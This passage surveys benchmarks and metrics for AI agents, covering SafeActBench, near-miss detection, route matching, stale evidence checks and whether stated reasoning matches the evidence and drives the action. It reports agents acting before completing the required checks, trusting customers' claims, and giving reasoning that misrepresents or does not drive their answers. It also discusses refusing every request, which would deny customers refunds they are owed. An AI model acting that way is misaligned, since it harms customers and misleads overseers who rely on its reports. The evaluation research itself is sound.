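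The ledger also covers the results of actions. The notice in step 4 has to quote R42, the number that this refund returned. A number from another refund would look just as valid to the customer but wouldn't meet the requirement.

### Ten agents on 656 cases

Lin and colleagues built these checks into SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases in customer service, engineering, law and finance, research, smart homes and healthcare. The cases follow five protocols.

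| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | 86 | Allow, block or defer an action that someone else proposes |
| Investigated non-action | 175 | Look into a request, then take no action |
| Single action | 131 | Establish the evidence, then take exactly one correct action |
| Chain of actions | 132 | Take two or more actions in a fixed order, using the results of earlier ones |
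| Branching actions | 132 | Take several actions in any order that respects their dependencies |

The researchers ran each of five models in two harnesses, one associated with the model's family (such as Claude Code for Claude) and one shared by all the models, built with the Inspect software. Each of the ten model-harness pairs attempted every case three times. The table gives success rates in percent, followed by two rates for the single-action cases.

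| Model and harness | Static | Non-action | Single | Chain | Branching | Premature action rate | Success once evidence was complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, Inspect | 96.5 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 43.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Inspect | 94.2 | 59.4 | 47.3 | 55.3 | 60.6 | 50.4 | 95.4 |
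| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 83.7 | 56.0 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Inspect | 94.2 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 54.5 | 52.3 | 37.0 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 77.9 | 44.0 | 31.3 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 93.2 |

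The premature action rate is

(runs whose first action attempt came before the required investigation was complete) / (runs with any action attempt)

Runs in which the agent never tried to act don't count in the denominator. The last column covers only runs whose first attempt came after the investigation was complete, and gives the share of them that succeeded. The success rate on single actions is therefore the product of three terms:

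success = P(attempt) × (1 − premature action rate) × P(success given complete evidence)

For Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, this is about 0.985 × 0.612 × 1.000, or 60.3%, where the 0.985 is calculated from the other figures. This agent succeeded whenever it gathered all the evidence before acting. Nearly all of its failures came from acting too early, so training it to carry out refunds more accurately would improve its success rate by almost nothing. Across the ten pairs, premature action rates range from 37.0% to 66.9%, and in nine of them the success rate after complete evidence is at least 93%.

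The denominator of the premature action rate can make an agent look better than it is. GLM-5.2 had a premature action rate of 66.9% in ZCode and 46.3% in Inspect, but it took no action in 37% of Inspect runs, compared with 1% of ZCode runs. Its total failure rate was nearly the same in both, at 69% and 68%, so the lower premature action rate doesn't show that Inspect makes it more careful. Evaluators should report the share of runs without an action alongside the premature action rate.

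The rate also depends on what counts as a complete investigation. A single-action case requires 6.5 lookups on average, and an agent that makes five of six required lookups is counted as premature, just like one that makes none. Some cases also require a specific source or number of queries, so an agent may be counted as premature when it already has enough evidence. The researchers reviewed 300 actions by hand on the narrower question of whether the evidence supported each action, and agreed with the scoring program on 295. A premature action isn't necessarily wrong, because the rate includes both correct refunds issued too early and refunds of the wrong charge.

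### Judging an action and carrying it out

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 97.7% on static judgments but only 60.3% on single actions. The two scores come from different cases, so Lin and colleagues also turned 100 single-action cases into static ones and tested three agents on both versions. The agents recognised the proposed action as valid in 95–99% of cases when given all the evidence, but succeeded in only 28–52% when they had to find the evidence and act. Every proposed action in this comparison was valid, so an agent could have scored 100% on the static version by approving everything. However, all three agents also rejected all 24 extra examples that contained a wrong detail.

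A further control greatly reduced the gap. It used three versions of each of 33 tasks: one with a valid action, one with a wrong detail in the action, and one with a decisive record missing. In both the static and interactive conditions, the agent received the proposed action and had to allow, block or defer it. In the interactive condition, it also had to gather the evidence itself. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 100.0% in the static condition and 94.9% in the interactive one, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%.

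Agents thus seem able to find and weigh evidence when asked whether an action is justified, but often skip this when asked to carry it out. However, the control graded only the decision, not whether the agent had completed its investigation, so easier scoring probably explains part of the improvement.

Agents can fail in more ways when a case requires several actions. In one case, Claude correctly submitted a compliance report, archived the receipt and created a deadline task. The simulator then rejected its last call, to close the filing, because the ledger had no entry for the legal rule that governs closing. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on the number that its first action had returned but attached the next action to the wrong record. In 12% to 80% of runs on chains of actions, depending on the pair, the agent tried at least once to act with a requirement missing.

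### Looking first and then declining

Sometimes the evidence shows that the agent should not act. An agent can pass a simple test of restraint by refusing everything, but it would then also refuse customers who are entitled to a refund. The 175 non-action cases in SafeActBench prevent an agent from passing this way by requiring "investigated non-action", which means the agent must complete the investigation that shows why it should not act before it declines. Flynt's test applies the same rule to correct refusals.

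The share of these cases in which agents stopped before completing the investigation ranged from 21.7% (Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code) to 62.9% (GLM-5.2 in ZCode). Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed 36.6% of the cases, nearly always because it declined too early (34.9% of the cases). At most, the remaining 1.7% could have involved an action it shouldn't have taken.

The agent must also give the right kind of refusal. In one case, a customer wanted a backdated refund for a cancelled subscription. Claude correctly searched for proof of the cancellation, found that none was available, and issued no refund. But the run failed because Claude reported that the request should be blocked instead of deferred until the proof turned up. A developer would want to know about the wrong label, but should keep it separate from failures to investigate.

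### When the decisive record is missing

An agent may look up the right record, find nothing and act anyway. To test for this, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases, so that no search could support the action. They left the instructions and tools unchanged. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each in its own family's harness.

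With the record removed, the agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than in the original cases, so the record did influence them. But they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also kept the record but changed it to rule out the action, which lowered the action rate by 55 to 70 points. The agents were evidently better at noticing that a record ruled out the action than at noticing that a record was missing.

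In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have returned it. The log doesn't show whether the agent requested the exact record in each call or made the call before acting. An evaluator who checks only that the agent called the right tool would pass nearly all of these runs, so the check has to confirm that the call returned the fact.

The researchers then varied how the agent learned about the gap. The table shows in how many of the 43 cases each agent acted without the record.

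| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| Relevant tool results handed to the agent together | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| System warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Requester says the record was checked and is fine | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The general warning had no clear effect. Handing over the results helped somewhat, but only Qwen's change was large enough to rule out chance. The requester's assurance helped most, although one might expect it to encourage the agent to go ahead. It may have worked because, unlike the warning, it points to the record that the agent failed to find. Each case was run only once, so this explanation needs more testing.

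Developers could also make the agent keep its own ledger. In a supplementary study, Lin and colleagues required agents to write down their open questions, look up the answers and cite the calls that supported the intended action. Success on single actions rose from 52.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and from 58.8% to 78.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash in Qwen Code. Claude's rate rose by six points and GLM's fell by about five. But on branching actions, Claude's rate fell from 65.9% to 39.4% and GPT's from 64.4% to 32.6%. In this set-up, the agent had to submit the whole plan before seeing the result of any action, which may explain the drops.

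### Correct results after skipped checks

A customer's assurance can also lead an agent to skip a check. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) studied agents that handle airline bookings under a policy that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. In one task, the customer said they had booked that morning, and several agents cancelled the reservation without checking the booking date. The customer was telling the truth, so the database ended up in the right state and the run passed. A customer who had booked a week earlier could make the same claim and also have the reservation cancelled.

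Such a run is called a near miss because the end state is correct but the agent skipped a check that the policy requires. In a similar case at a clinic, a patient asks for an appointment and mentions being a Gold member. Almost every agent calculated the price without looking up the membership.

These agents seem to have taken the customer's word for it instead of looking it up. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, nearly all the agents that acted without the record had queried the relevant tool, so the requester's assurance probably conflicted with what they had found. That could explain why a claim made agents less careful at the airline and more careful in SafeActBench.

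To find near misses, Rabinovich and colleagues used ToolGuard, an existing system that turns a written policy into short programs, or guards, for checking actions. Their method has four steps:

1. Find each call in the run that changes the database, such as a cancellation.
2. Run the guard for that call and note which facts it looks up, such as the booking date.
3. Search the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information.
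4. If there is none, and the final state is correct, count a near miss.

Step 3 allows for different ways of gathering evidence. For example, an agent can check that a flight is available by asking for its status or by listing all flights between the two airports.

Six models each attempted 50 tasks four times. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs in which an agent changed the database. Most involved changing a flight without checking that the new one was available. In others, agents charged the original booking's payment method without checking that it was still valid.

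Those percentages understate the problem for some models, because the denominator includes runs that ended in the wrong state and so could not be near misses. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72b changed the database in 144 runs but had fewer than 80 passing runs in all. Its 12 near misses are 8% of the runs that changed the database but at least 15% of the passing runs. A measure of how far to trust a passing run should include only passing runs in the denominator.

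*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports such a figure, counting calls instead of runs. In passing runs by an ordinary agent, 25.4% of database changes in an airline test and 47.6% in a retail test lacked a lookup that the policy required. With PolicyGuide, a system that guides the agent through the whole workflow, the rates fell to 15.6% and 34.7%. With PolicyGuard, which checks single actions, the rate was higher in the airline test (32.5%) and almost the same in retail (47.3%). Perhaps such a check allows a permitted action even when the agent hasn't done the lookup.

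### Matching a route or checking dependencies

Both SafeActBench and the near-miss method define what must come before an action and leave the rest of the route open. A simpler approach is to compare the agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Earth-Agent*, do this for 248 questions about satellite data, such as how the temperature of an area has changed. Experts wrote a solution for each question using a set of 104 tools, and the agent receives four scores for its resemblance to that solution:

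- Any order: the share of the reference's distinct tools that the agent used at some point.
- In order: the share of the reference sequence, counted from its beginning, that appears in the run in the same order. Other calls may come in between.
- Exact match: the share of the reference sequence that the agent reproduced before its first deviation.
- Parameters: the same as exact match, except that the inputs to each tool must match too.

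In the refund example, suppose the reference is to list all charges, check that C2 is eligible, refund C2 and notify the customer. The table applies the four formulas to five possible runs to show what goes wrong.

| Run | Refund supported? | Any order | In order | Exact match | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Check eligibility, list charges, refund, notify | Yes | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
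| Open C1 and C2 separately, check eligibility, refund, notify | Yes | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| List charges, refund, check eligibility, notify | No | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| List charges, check eligibility of C1, refund C2, notify | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |

The second and third runs are good because the agent had every fact before it issued the refund. Yet both get lower marks than the two unsupported runs on each of the last three scores. The any-order score avoids most of this penalty but can't detect an agent that acts first and checks the facts afterwards.

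This makes published matching scores hard to interpret. In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 66.0%, compared with 51.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But DeepSeek matched the reference more closely on all four scores, including 78.3% against 68.7% on the score that ignored tool order. GPT-5 may have found other valid routes, or it may have reached some answers without the necessary analysis. The second explanation is possible because leading models still scored about 37% without any tools. When the question spelled out the steps, GPT-5 followed the reference order more closely, but its accuracy fell to 62.4%.

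*EO-Gym* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), another test with satellite images, uses a stricter any-order score, in which a run matches only if the agent used every tool in the reference. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved 63% of the questions within three attempts, but their match rates were 37% and 69%. The reference routes come from another model, GPT-4.1, which makes it still harder to tell a skipped step from a different method. *EO-Gym* also counts any run without a tool call as a failure, which is crude but useful because every valid route in this test uses tools. One small Qwen model made no calls in 36% of its runs.

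Reference matching is easy to apply once someone has written the solution, and it suits some procedures because their steps have a fixed order. Feng and colleagues point out that an unnecessary transformation of satellite data can spoil every later step. Even then, an evaluator can state the required order as a dependency and leave the other steps unconstrained.

Checking dependencies takes more work, because someone has to list what each action needs and which alternatives are equivalent. The checking program also needs testing on valid runs that differ from the expected one. Lin and colleagues' program accepted all 132 runs with independent actions swapped and all 89 in which a different tool supplied the same fact. It rejected all 20 runs with evidence about the wrong entity and all 30 with outdated evidence. An earlier version had wrongly rejected four valid runs because of a date-handling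 error, which the researchers found only through this kind of test.

### Evidence that has gone stale

Evidence can come before the action and still be out of date. Another employee may refund C2 after the agent reads it, or a button may move on a web page while the agent is deciding to click it. For agents that act on images, Li and Wang (2026), in *TWS-V*, record the source, context, target and time of the evidence behind each action, and check the action again just before it runs.

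Times are often uncertain, so they use the greatest age that the evidence could have:

greatest age = latest possible time of the action − earliest possible time of the observation

For example, if the harness took a screenshot between 10:00:00 and 10:00:01 and the click happens between 10:00:08 and 10:00:09, the evidence may be nine seconds old. If the clocks can't be compared, the age stays "unknown" and the evidence doesn't automatically pass.

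A page can change within a second or stay the same for a week, so Li and Wang check more than the age of the evidence. They also compare the area around the target in the old and current screenshots. If it has changed, the agent looks for the target again. They tested this selective check against three alternatives in 180 runs each on simple web tasks, some with moved, removed or duplicated buttons.

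| Policy | Completed | Wrong actions | Declined | New searches for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the old position | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Search again at random | 95 | 40 | 34 | 110 |
| Search again if the target area changed | 119 | 20 | 41 | 104 |
| Always search again | 99 | 0 | 81 | 261 |

All 20 wrong actions under the selective check came from one condition, in which the researchers added an exact copy of the button to the page. In one version the original button stayed where it was, and in the other it swapped places with the copy. The screenshots were byte-for-byte identical, but a click on the original position was correct only in the first version.

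No check of the screenshot can solve this. A checker receives the same evidence in both versions, so it must approve the click with the same probability p in each. It then approves the wrong click with probability p and rejects the right one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. The selective check approved every click, so it completed all 20 runs in one version and failed all 20 in the other. The policy of always searching again found two matching buttons and declined to click in all 40 runs. Doing better requires other evidence, such as the button's identifier in the page's code.

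A fresh search can also return a wrong position, so the new evidence needs checking. In another experiment, Li and Wang deliberately shifted some of the new positions. Agents that accepted them unchecked made 18 wrong clicks and completed 78 of 96 runs cleanly. With a check on the new position, they completed all 96 but used 90 searches instead of 66. The results show that the check works, but not how often an agent would need it, because the researchers introduced the errors.

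Checks can also block good actions. In a simulated robot task, Li and Wang moved a banana by about 10 centimetres as the arm was reaching for it. The robot's model produced a usable new movement, but the check rejected it, and the run timed out after 1,050 steps. Without the check, the arm completed the task in 224 steps with the same movement. This was a single scene, and the check used an outside camera. An added check using the robot's wrist camera accepted the movement.

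## Comparing stated reasoning with evidence and action

An agent can obtain its evidence in time and still ignore it. To find out whether it did, evaluators often read its stated reasoning, the text that the model writes before it acts. A single score for "consistency" can mix up three separate questions about this text:

- Does the reasoning match what the agent observed?
- Does the action follow from the reasoning?
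- Did the reasoning influence the action?

An agent can fail on any one of these and pass on the others. The table gives a constructed example of each failure, in which the household robot must report whether the stove is off.

| Failure | Camera image | Stated reasoning | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning doesn't match the evidence | A closed kitchen door | All the knobs point to off, so the stove is off. | Off |
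| Answer doesn't follow from the reasoning | One knob turned to high | One knob is on high, so the stove is on. | Off |
| Reasoning has no influence | All knobs at off | All the knobs point to off, so the stove is off. | Off, and still "off" when an evaluator edits both the image and the reasoning to put a knob on high |

In the top row, the reasoning and the answer agree, but both rest on something the robot never saw. An evaluator who compares only the two would pass this run. In the bottom row, the original run contains no error, so the evaluator can find the fault only by changing something and running the model again. Sakib and colleagues found that web agents' decisions scored higher than their explanations, but such a gap doesn't show which of these failures caused it.

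### Reasoning that doesn't match the evidence

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning with evidence in search agents, which answer questions by querying a search engine several times. For its benchmark, SeekBench, three experts labelled more than 1,800 steps from 190 runs.

Each reasoning step gets a type. In information synthesis, the agent draws a conclusion from its search results. In plan formation, it decides what to search for next, and in state assessment, it assesses what it still doesn't know. Each step also gets a groundedness label, G. The labeller splits the step into separate factual claims and looks for a passage in the search results that directly supports each one. G is 1 if every claim has such a passage and 0 otherwise. For example, "the director was born in Lyon in 1950" gets a 0 if the results give the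 city but not the year.

The search results get a score too, called the evidence state:

E = C + Q

C is 1 if the results are clear, and Q is 1 if they contain enough information to answer the query. E is therefore 0 for poor evidence, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for good evidence. The groundedness of a run is the share of its reasoning steps with G = 1, which splits up by evidence state:

groundedness = sum over k = 0, 1, 2 of P(E = k) × P(G = 1 given E = k)

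Suppose an agent takes half its reasoning steps with poor evidence, and 10% of those steps are grounded. It takes the other half with good evidence, and 60% of those are grounded. Its overall groundedness score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. The agent could raise that score by searching better, so that it has good evidence more often, without changing how it reasons.

GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 runs of six agents based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Four had learned to search by reinforcement learning, one had only a prompt with worked examples ("few-shot"), and one was the plain model. The answer score, F1, measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer.

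| Agent | Answer score (F1) | Steps grounded, partial evidence | Steps grounded, good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 50% | 55% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 10% | 14% |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 47–51% | 47–51% |
| Few-shot | 36.0 | 49% | 64% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 47–51% | 47–51% |
| Plain model | 33.5 | 49% | 64% |

Reinforcement learning mostly raised the answer scores but didn't make the reasoning better grounded. It did improve the timing of answers. The plain model answered without ever having good evidence in 63.1% of runs, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents.

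The few-shot agent had the highest groundedness overall, at only 0.27. Most agents grounded 7–9% of their steps when the evidence was poor. If the few-shot agent did too, it must have taken more than half its reasoning steps with poor evidence, so its searching explains much of its low score.

The scores by type need more caution, because the labelling rules count a step that contains only a plan and no factual claim as not grounded. "I should look up the director next" gets a 0, although it contains nothing that evidence could support. This rule lowers the scores for plan formation, which Shao, Lin and colleagues describe as the agents' greatest weakness and on which every agent scored below 0.2. Search-R1 scored 0.63 on information synthesis but 0.08 overall, so syntheses can make up at most about an eighth of its reasoning steps. When the researchers had the trained agents write answers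 from other agents' search results, Search-R1 improved the answers most, by 1.27 points on average, so its overall score evidently understates the quality of its reasoning. Evaluators should leave steps without factual claims out of the calculation.

In one run, a ReSearch agent had to say who won the first series of Celebrity Big Brother. Its search results named the comedian Jack Dee as the winner, but the agent wrote that it still had to clarify which series was meant, and kept searching. It eventually gave the right answer. The evidence checks described earlier would count this run as a supported success, because the agent had the evidence before it answered. An evaluator would have to read the agent's reasoning to see that it had passed over that evidence when it first found it.

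### Correct answers that point to the wrong part of an image

Some models can crop an image to zoom in, then reason about the crop. An evaluator can check whether a crop shows the relevant evidence by measuring where it lies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with ViEBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. Half test perception, and half also require reasoning from background knowledge. For each question, annotators drew a box around the smallest region a model needs to see. On average, the box covers 0.32% of the image in the perception questions and 0.63% in the reasoning questions.

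The test of a crop is

overlap = the larger of (shared area / area of the box) and (shared area / area of the crop)

A crop passes if its overlap is above 0.5. This test is lenient, since a crop of the entire image contains the whole box and passes. A crop that fails misses at least half of the evidence and consists mostly of other parts of the image.

The table shows the results on the 100 reasoning questions. The percentages appear to cover only the runs in which the model zoomed.

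| Model | Questions with a zoom | Right region, right answer | Right region, wrong answer | Wrong region, right answer | Wrong region, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 100% | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 80% | 40% | 23% | 23% | 15% |
| Mini-o3 | 97% | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95% | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% |

DeepEyes zoomed in on the wrong region in 33 of its 60 correct answers to reasoning questions (55%) and 38 of its 79 correct answers to perception questions (48%). Thyme's published rate for reasoning questions is higher, at 57%, but it zoomed in on only 7% of those questions, so that figure is probably based on only seven runs, four of which zoomed in on the wrong region.

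In one case, Thyme had to name the colour of a hat worn by a child in a yellow shirt. It wrote that it would zoom in on the child, but it cropped a piece of the background instead and still named the right colour. The model also had the full image, so it may not have been guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered from the full image without zooming, scored 74% on the perception questions and 58% on the reasoning questions. A wrong crop does show that the answer can't have come from the evidence cited in the reasoning.

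Mini-o3 found the right region equally often on the perception and reasoning halves of the test, but its accuracy was 73% on perception and 58% on reasoning. A model's description can also be wrong when the crop is right. Pixel Reasoner once cropped the right child, but its output described the child as sitting when the child was standing.

### Actions that don't follow from the reasoning

An evaluator can check whether an answer follows from the reasoning without knowing whether the reasoning is true. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, give the example of a model asked what colour "the car" is in a photo with several cars. The model correctly lists every car and its colour, then answers with a single colour.

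The paper divides errors into two kinds. Let I be the image, Q the question and d the decision to be made. The evidence that the model extracts from the image is e(I), its final answer is Â, and P is the procedure that leads from the evidence to the appropriate decision. In a perceptual failure, e(I) lacks the fact that settles the decision. In a process failure, e(I) contains that fact, but Â differs from P(e(I), Q, d). The consistency score is

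consistency = 1 if Â = P(e(I), Q, d), otherwise 0

In the car example, P means giving the colour if there is only one candidate, and otherwise listing the candidates or asking which one the user means. A model that reports a red car and a blue car but answers "red" scores 0. A model that overlooks the blue car and answers "red" scores 1, because its answer follows from what it reported. A model that invents a second car and asks which one the user means also scores 1, for the same reason.

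The researchers tested five models on photos from COCO, a standard image collection, that contained several candidates. They used 457 photos for two of the models and only 100 for the other three. The table shows how often each model committed to a single answer anyway.

| Model | No help | Told to list candidates first | Candidates marked in the image | Marked, with a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
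| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.5% | 54.7% | 98.9% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.8% | 48.9% | 90.2% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99.0% | 62.0% | 95.0% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 100.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.0% | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, models that correctly list the candidates still commit to one answer more than 95% of the time, but that figure comes from the condition with no help. After an instruction to list the candidates, four models committed to one answer 49–85% of the time, and Gemini did so 10% of the time. Even these rates probably overstate process failure, because they cover all the photos, including any where the model's list was incomplete. A cleaner measure would count only the responses that listed several candidates.

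Marking the candidates hardly helped four of the models, so they don't seem to have lacked visual information. The procedure told the models to inspect the candidates, judge whether the evidence picks out one of them, and then decide. With it, each of the five models committed to a single answer in at most 12% of cases. They still answered directly on 99.6% of photos with only one candidate, so they weren't asking for clarification every time. The pattern was similar on a second image collection, GQA, except for Gemini, which over-committed more often with the procedure (38%) than after only listing the candidates (25%).

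Part of this improvement may come from telling the models which answers the test accepts. A person who asks about "the car" often means the most prominent one, and a model may reasonably assume so. The procedure tells the models that they may list the candidates or ask which one is meant. The result shows that the models could follow the rule, but not that they were already trying to follow it.

### What a supplied procedure changed

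The other two experiments in *Seeing Is Not Enough* measure accuracy instead of consistency. They show when a reasoning procedure helps, but not how often a model contradicts itself.

One experiment tested models on 100 captions about spatial relations in photos, each either true or false. The procedure had the model describe the relevant objects, check only the evidence for the stated relation, and then commit to an answer. Gemini's accuracy rose from 44% to 87%, but it reached 86% when told only to describe the evidence. Its starting score was also below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than perception was probably lowering it. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 66% to 77% and Mistral fell from 73% to 70%. With only 100 captions, both of these changes could be due to chance.

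In the last experiment, the model had to name the current stage of an activity from a photo, for instance whether a tool was about to touch an object, was already working on it, or had finished. The table gives average accuracy for the five models on four kinds of activity, with 60 photos each. The "matched procedure" gives the model the two stages the photo lies between and what to check to tell them apart.

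| Activity | No help | Best ordinary step-by-step prompt | General procedure | Matched procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical change | 26.7% | 44.3% | 38.3% | 80.0% |
| Assembly | 44.7% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 79.7% |
| Traffic | 52.7% | 52.7% | 48.3% | 74.3% |
| Object use | 37.0% | 39.3% | 32.7% | 59.7% |

The general procedure was no better than ordinary step-by-step prompting, and on three of the four activities it was slightly worse than no help. The matched procedure did much better, but it relies on human labels that an agent wouldn't have. When three of the models had to identify which two stages to compare, they were right only 35–62% of the time, and the benefit almost disappeared.

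Narrowing the choice to two stages also makes the task easier. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they gave models the two stage names but not what to check. Models scored 21 to 28 points higher with the full matched procedure than with this control. But that procedure also included formatting instructions, and the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. When they excluded those answers, the margin was 7 to 17 points for four models and slightly negative for GLM-4.6V. On photos of craft activities, adding the description to the stage names lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 42.9%. Supplying a procedure can therefore fix some failures, but evaluators can't assume that more structured reasoning leads to better decisions.

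### A model judge for robot actions

With a robot arm, there is no short answer to compare with the reasoning, only a series of movements. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DualVLA*, gave this comparison to GPT-4o. The judge receives the task, a sequence of images from the run and the robot's written reasoning. It gives marks from 0 to 10 for the quality of the reasoning (R), the smoothness and precision of the actions (A), whether they help with the task (I), and how well they match the reasoning (RA). For robots that write out their reasoning, the overall score is

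VLA Score = (R + A × I) / 2 × RA × B

where B is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. The researchers' own model, DualVLA, averaged 74.0% for reasoning but only 51.0% for alignment. For Magma, another robot model, the figures were 66.0% and 36.0%.

These numbers suggest that the robots often don't do what they write, but the alignment score seems to depend heavily on whether the task succeeded. DualVLA's VLA Score averaged 42.9%, and failed runs add nothing to it. The other factors in the formula are at most 1, so successful runs must supply at least 42.9 of the 51.0 points of average alignment. With a success rate of 61.0%, alignment must average at least 70% in successful runs and at most 21% in failed ones, assuming all these figures come from the same runs.

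A robot that writes "move to the can" and then misses the can probably gets a low alignment score, although it tried to do what it wrote. Fang and colleagues report failures in which the robot reasons correctly but can't reach or handle the target. Recording where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help distinguish a clumsy movement towards the right object from a movement towards the wrong one.

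The score also depends on GPT-4o's ability to read robot movements from images. The researchers gave it similar examples from 100 runs whose marks human experts had corrected. They cite earlier work on how well such models understand video to support the approach, but they do not report how often GPT-4o's judgments of alignment match those of people.

### Whether the reasoning influenced the answer

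To learn whether the reasoning matters, an evaluator can run an intervention test on it. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, did this with DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, whose reasoning alternates between text and crops. In one test, GPT-4o inserted mistakes into the text while the crops stayed the same. In the other, the researchers kept the text and replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the image. The effect of each change is

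effect = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

Corrupted crops had much less effect than corrupted text, and in some cases accuracy rose slightly. On V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large images, *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 0.52 points, or one question, for corrupted crops and 13 points for corrupted text. The true influence of the crops may be larger, because gains and losses can cancel out in an accuracy figure. Counting changed answers would avoid this problem.

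The 13-point loss shows that the text influenced the answers, but it also reveals a weakness, because the models often followed the false text even though the correct crop was still available. A careful model would notice the contradiction and correct the text. The inserted mistake would then have little effect on its answers, just as it would for a model whose answers don't depend on its stated reasoning. An evaluator can distinguish the two by reading what the model writes after the mistake.

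A model that always received crops in training may also behave oddly when they are wrong or missing in testing. Shao, Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training too. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 examples in the usual way. The other copy wrote the same kind of requests for crops but, in both training and testing, received only a short message that the image had been skipped. Both copies still had the original image. The copy without crops averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks, and the copy with crops averaged 69.8%.

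The researchers conclude that the useful part is the text the model writes when it asks for a crop, which says where to look and what to look for. They support this with a test of Gemini 3 Flash on 1,000 questions from the training data. It scored 51.2% from the question alone, 73.5% with the image, 73.1% with the request text instead of the image, and 79.4% with both. But a model that had seen the image wrote that text, so the text may contain part of the answer, as when a request to inspect "the white helmet" reveals the helmet's colour.

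In a smaller experiment, removing the reasoning from the training examples while keeping the crop coordinates lowered average accuracy on three benchmarks from 73.1% to 61.8%. This is better evidence that written reasoning affects these models' answers. However, the untrained model scored 73.9% on the six main benchmarks when it answered immediately, without crops or requests. Both trained copies scored lower, so these benchmarks provide little evidence about tasks where a model needs to zoom in. The work also covers only one model and one set of training data.

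### Testing a single look

Average accuracy can't show whether a particular look mattered. For that, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, stop a run just before the model receives a crop and compare three ways of continuing. The model answers at once, answers after receiving the real crop, or answers after receiving random patches of the same size from the same image. If U is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, then

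D = U(real crop) − U(answering at once)

E = U(real crop) − average U(random patches)

D measures whether the look was needed, and E measures whether the model used the pixels it received. This E is unrelated to the evidence state in SeekBench. The constructed values below show the four possible combinations.

| Kind of look | U, at once | U, random patches | U, real crop | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
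| Needed and used | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Needed, but any crop would do | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Used, but not needed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues call a look spurious unless both D and E exceed a small threshold. On V\*Bench, 87.4% of looks by DeepEyes were spurious, compared with 68.1% for Pixel Reasoner and 40.7% for Mini-o3.

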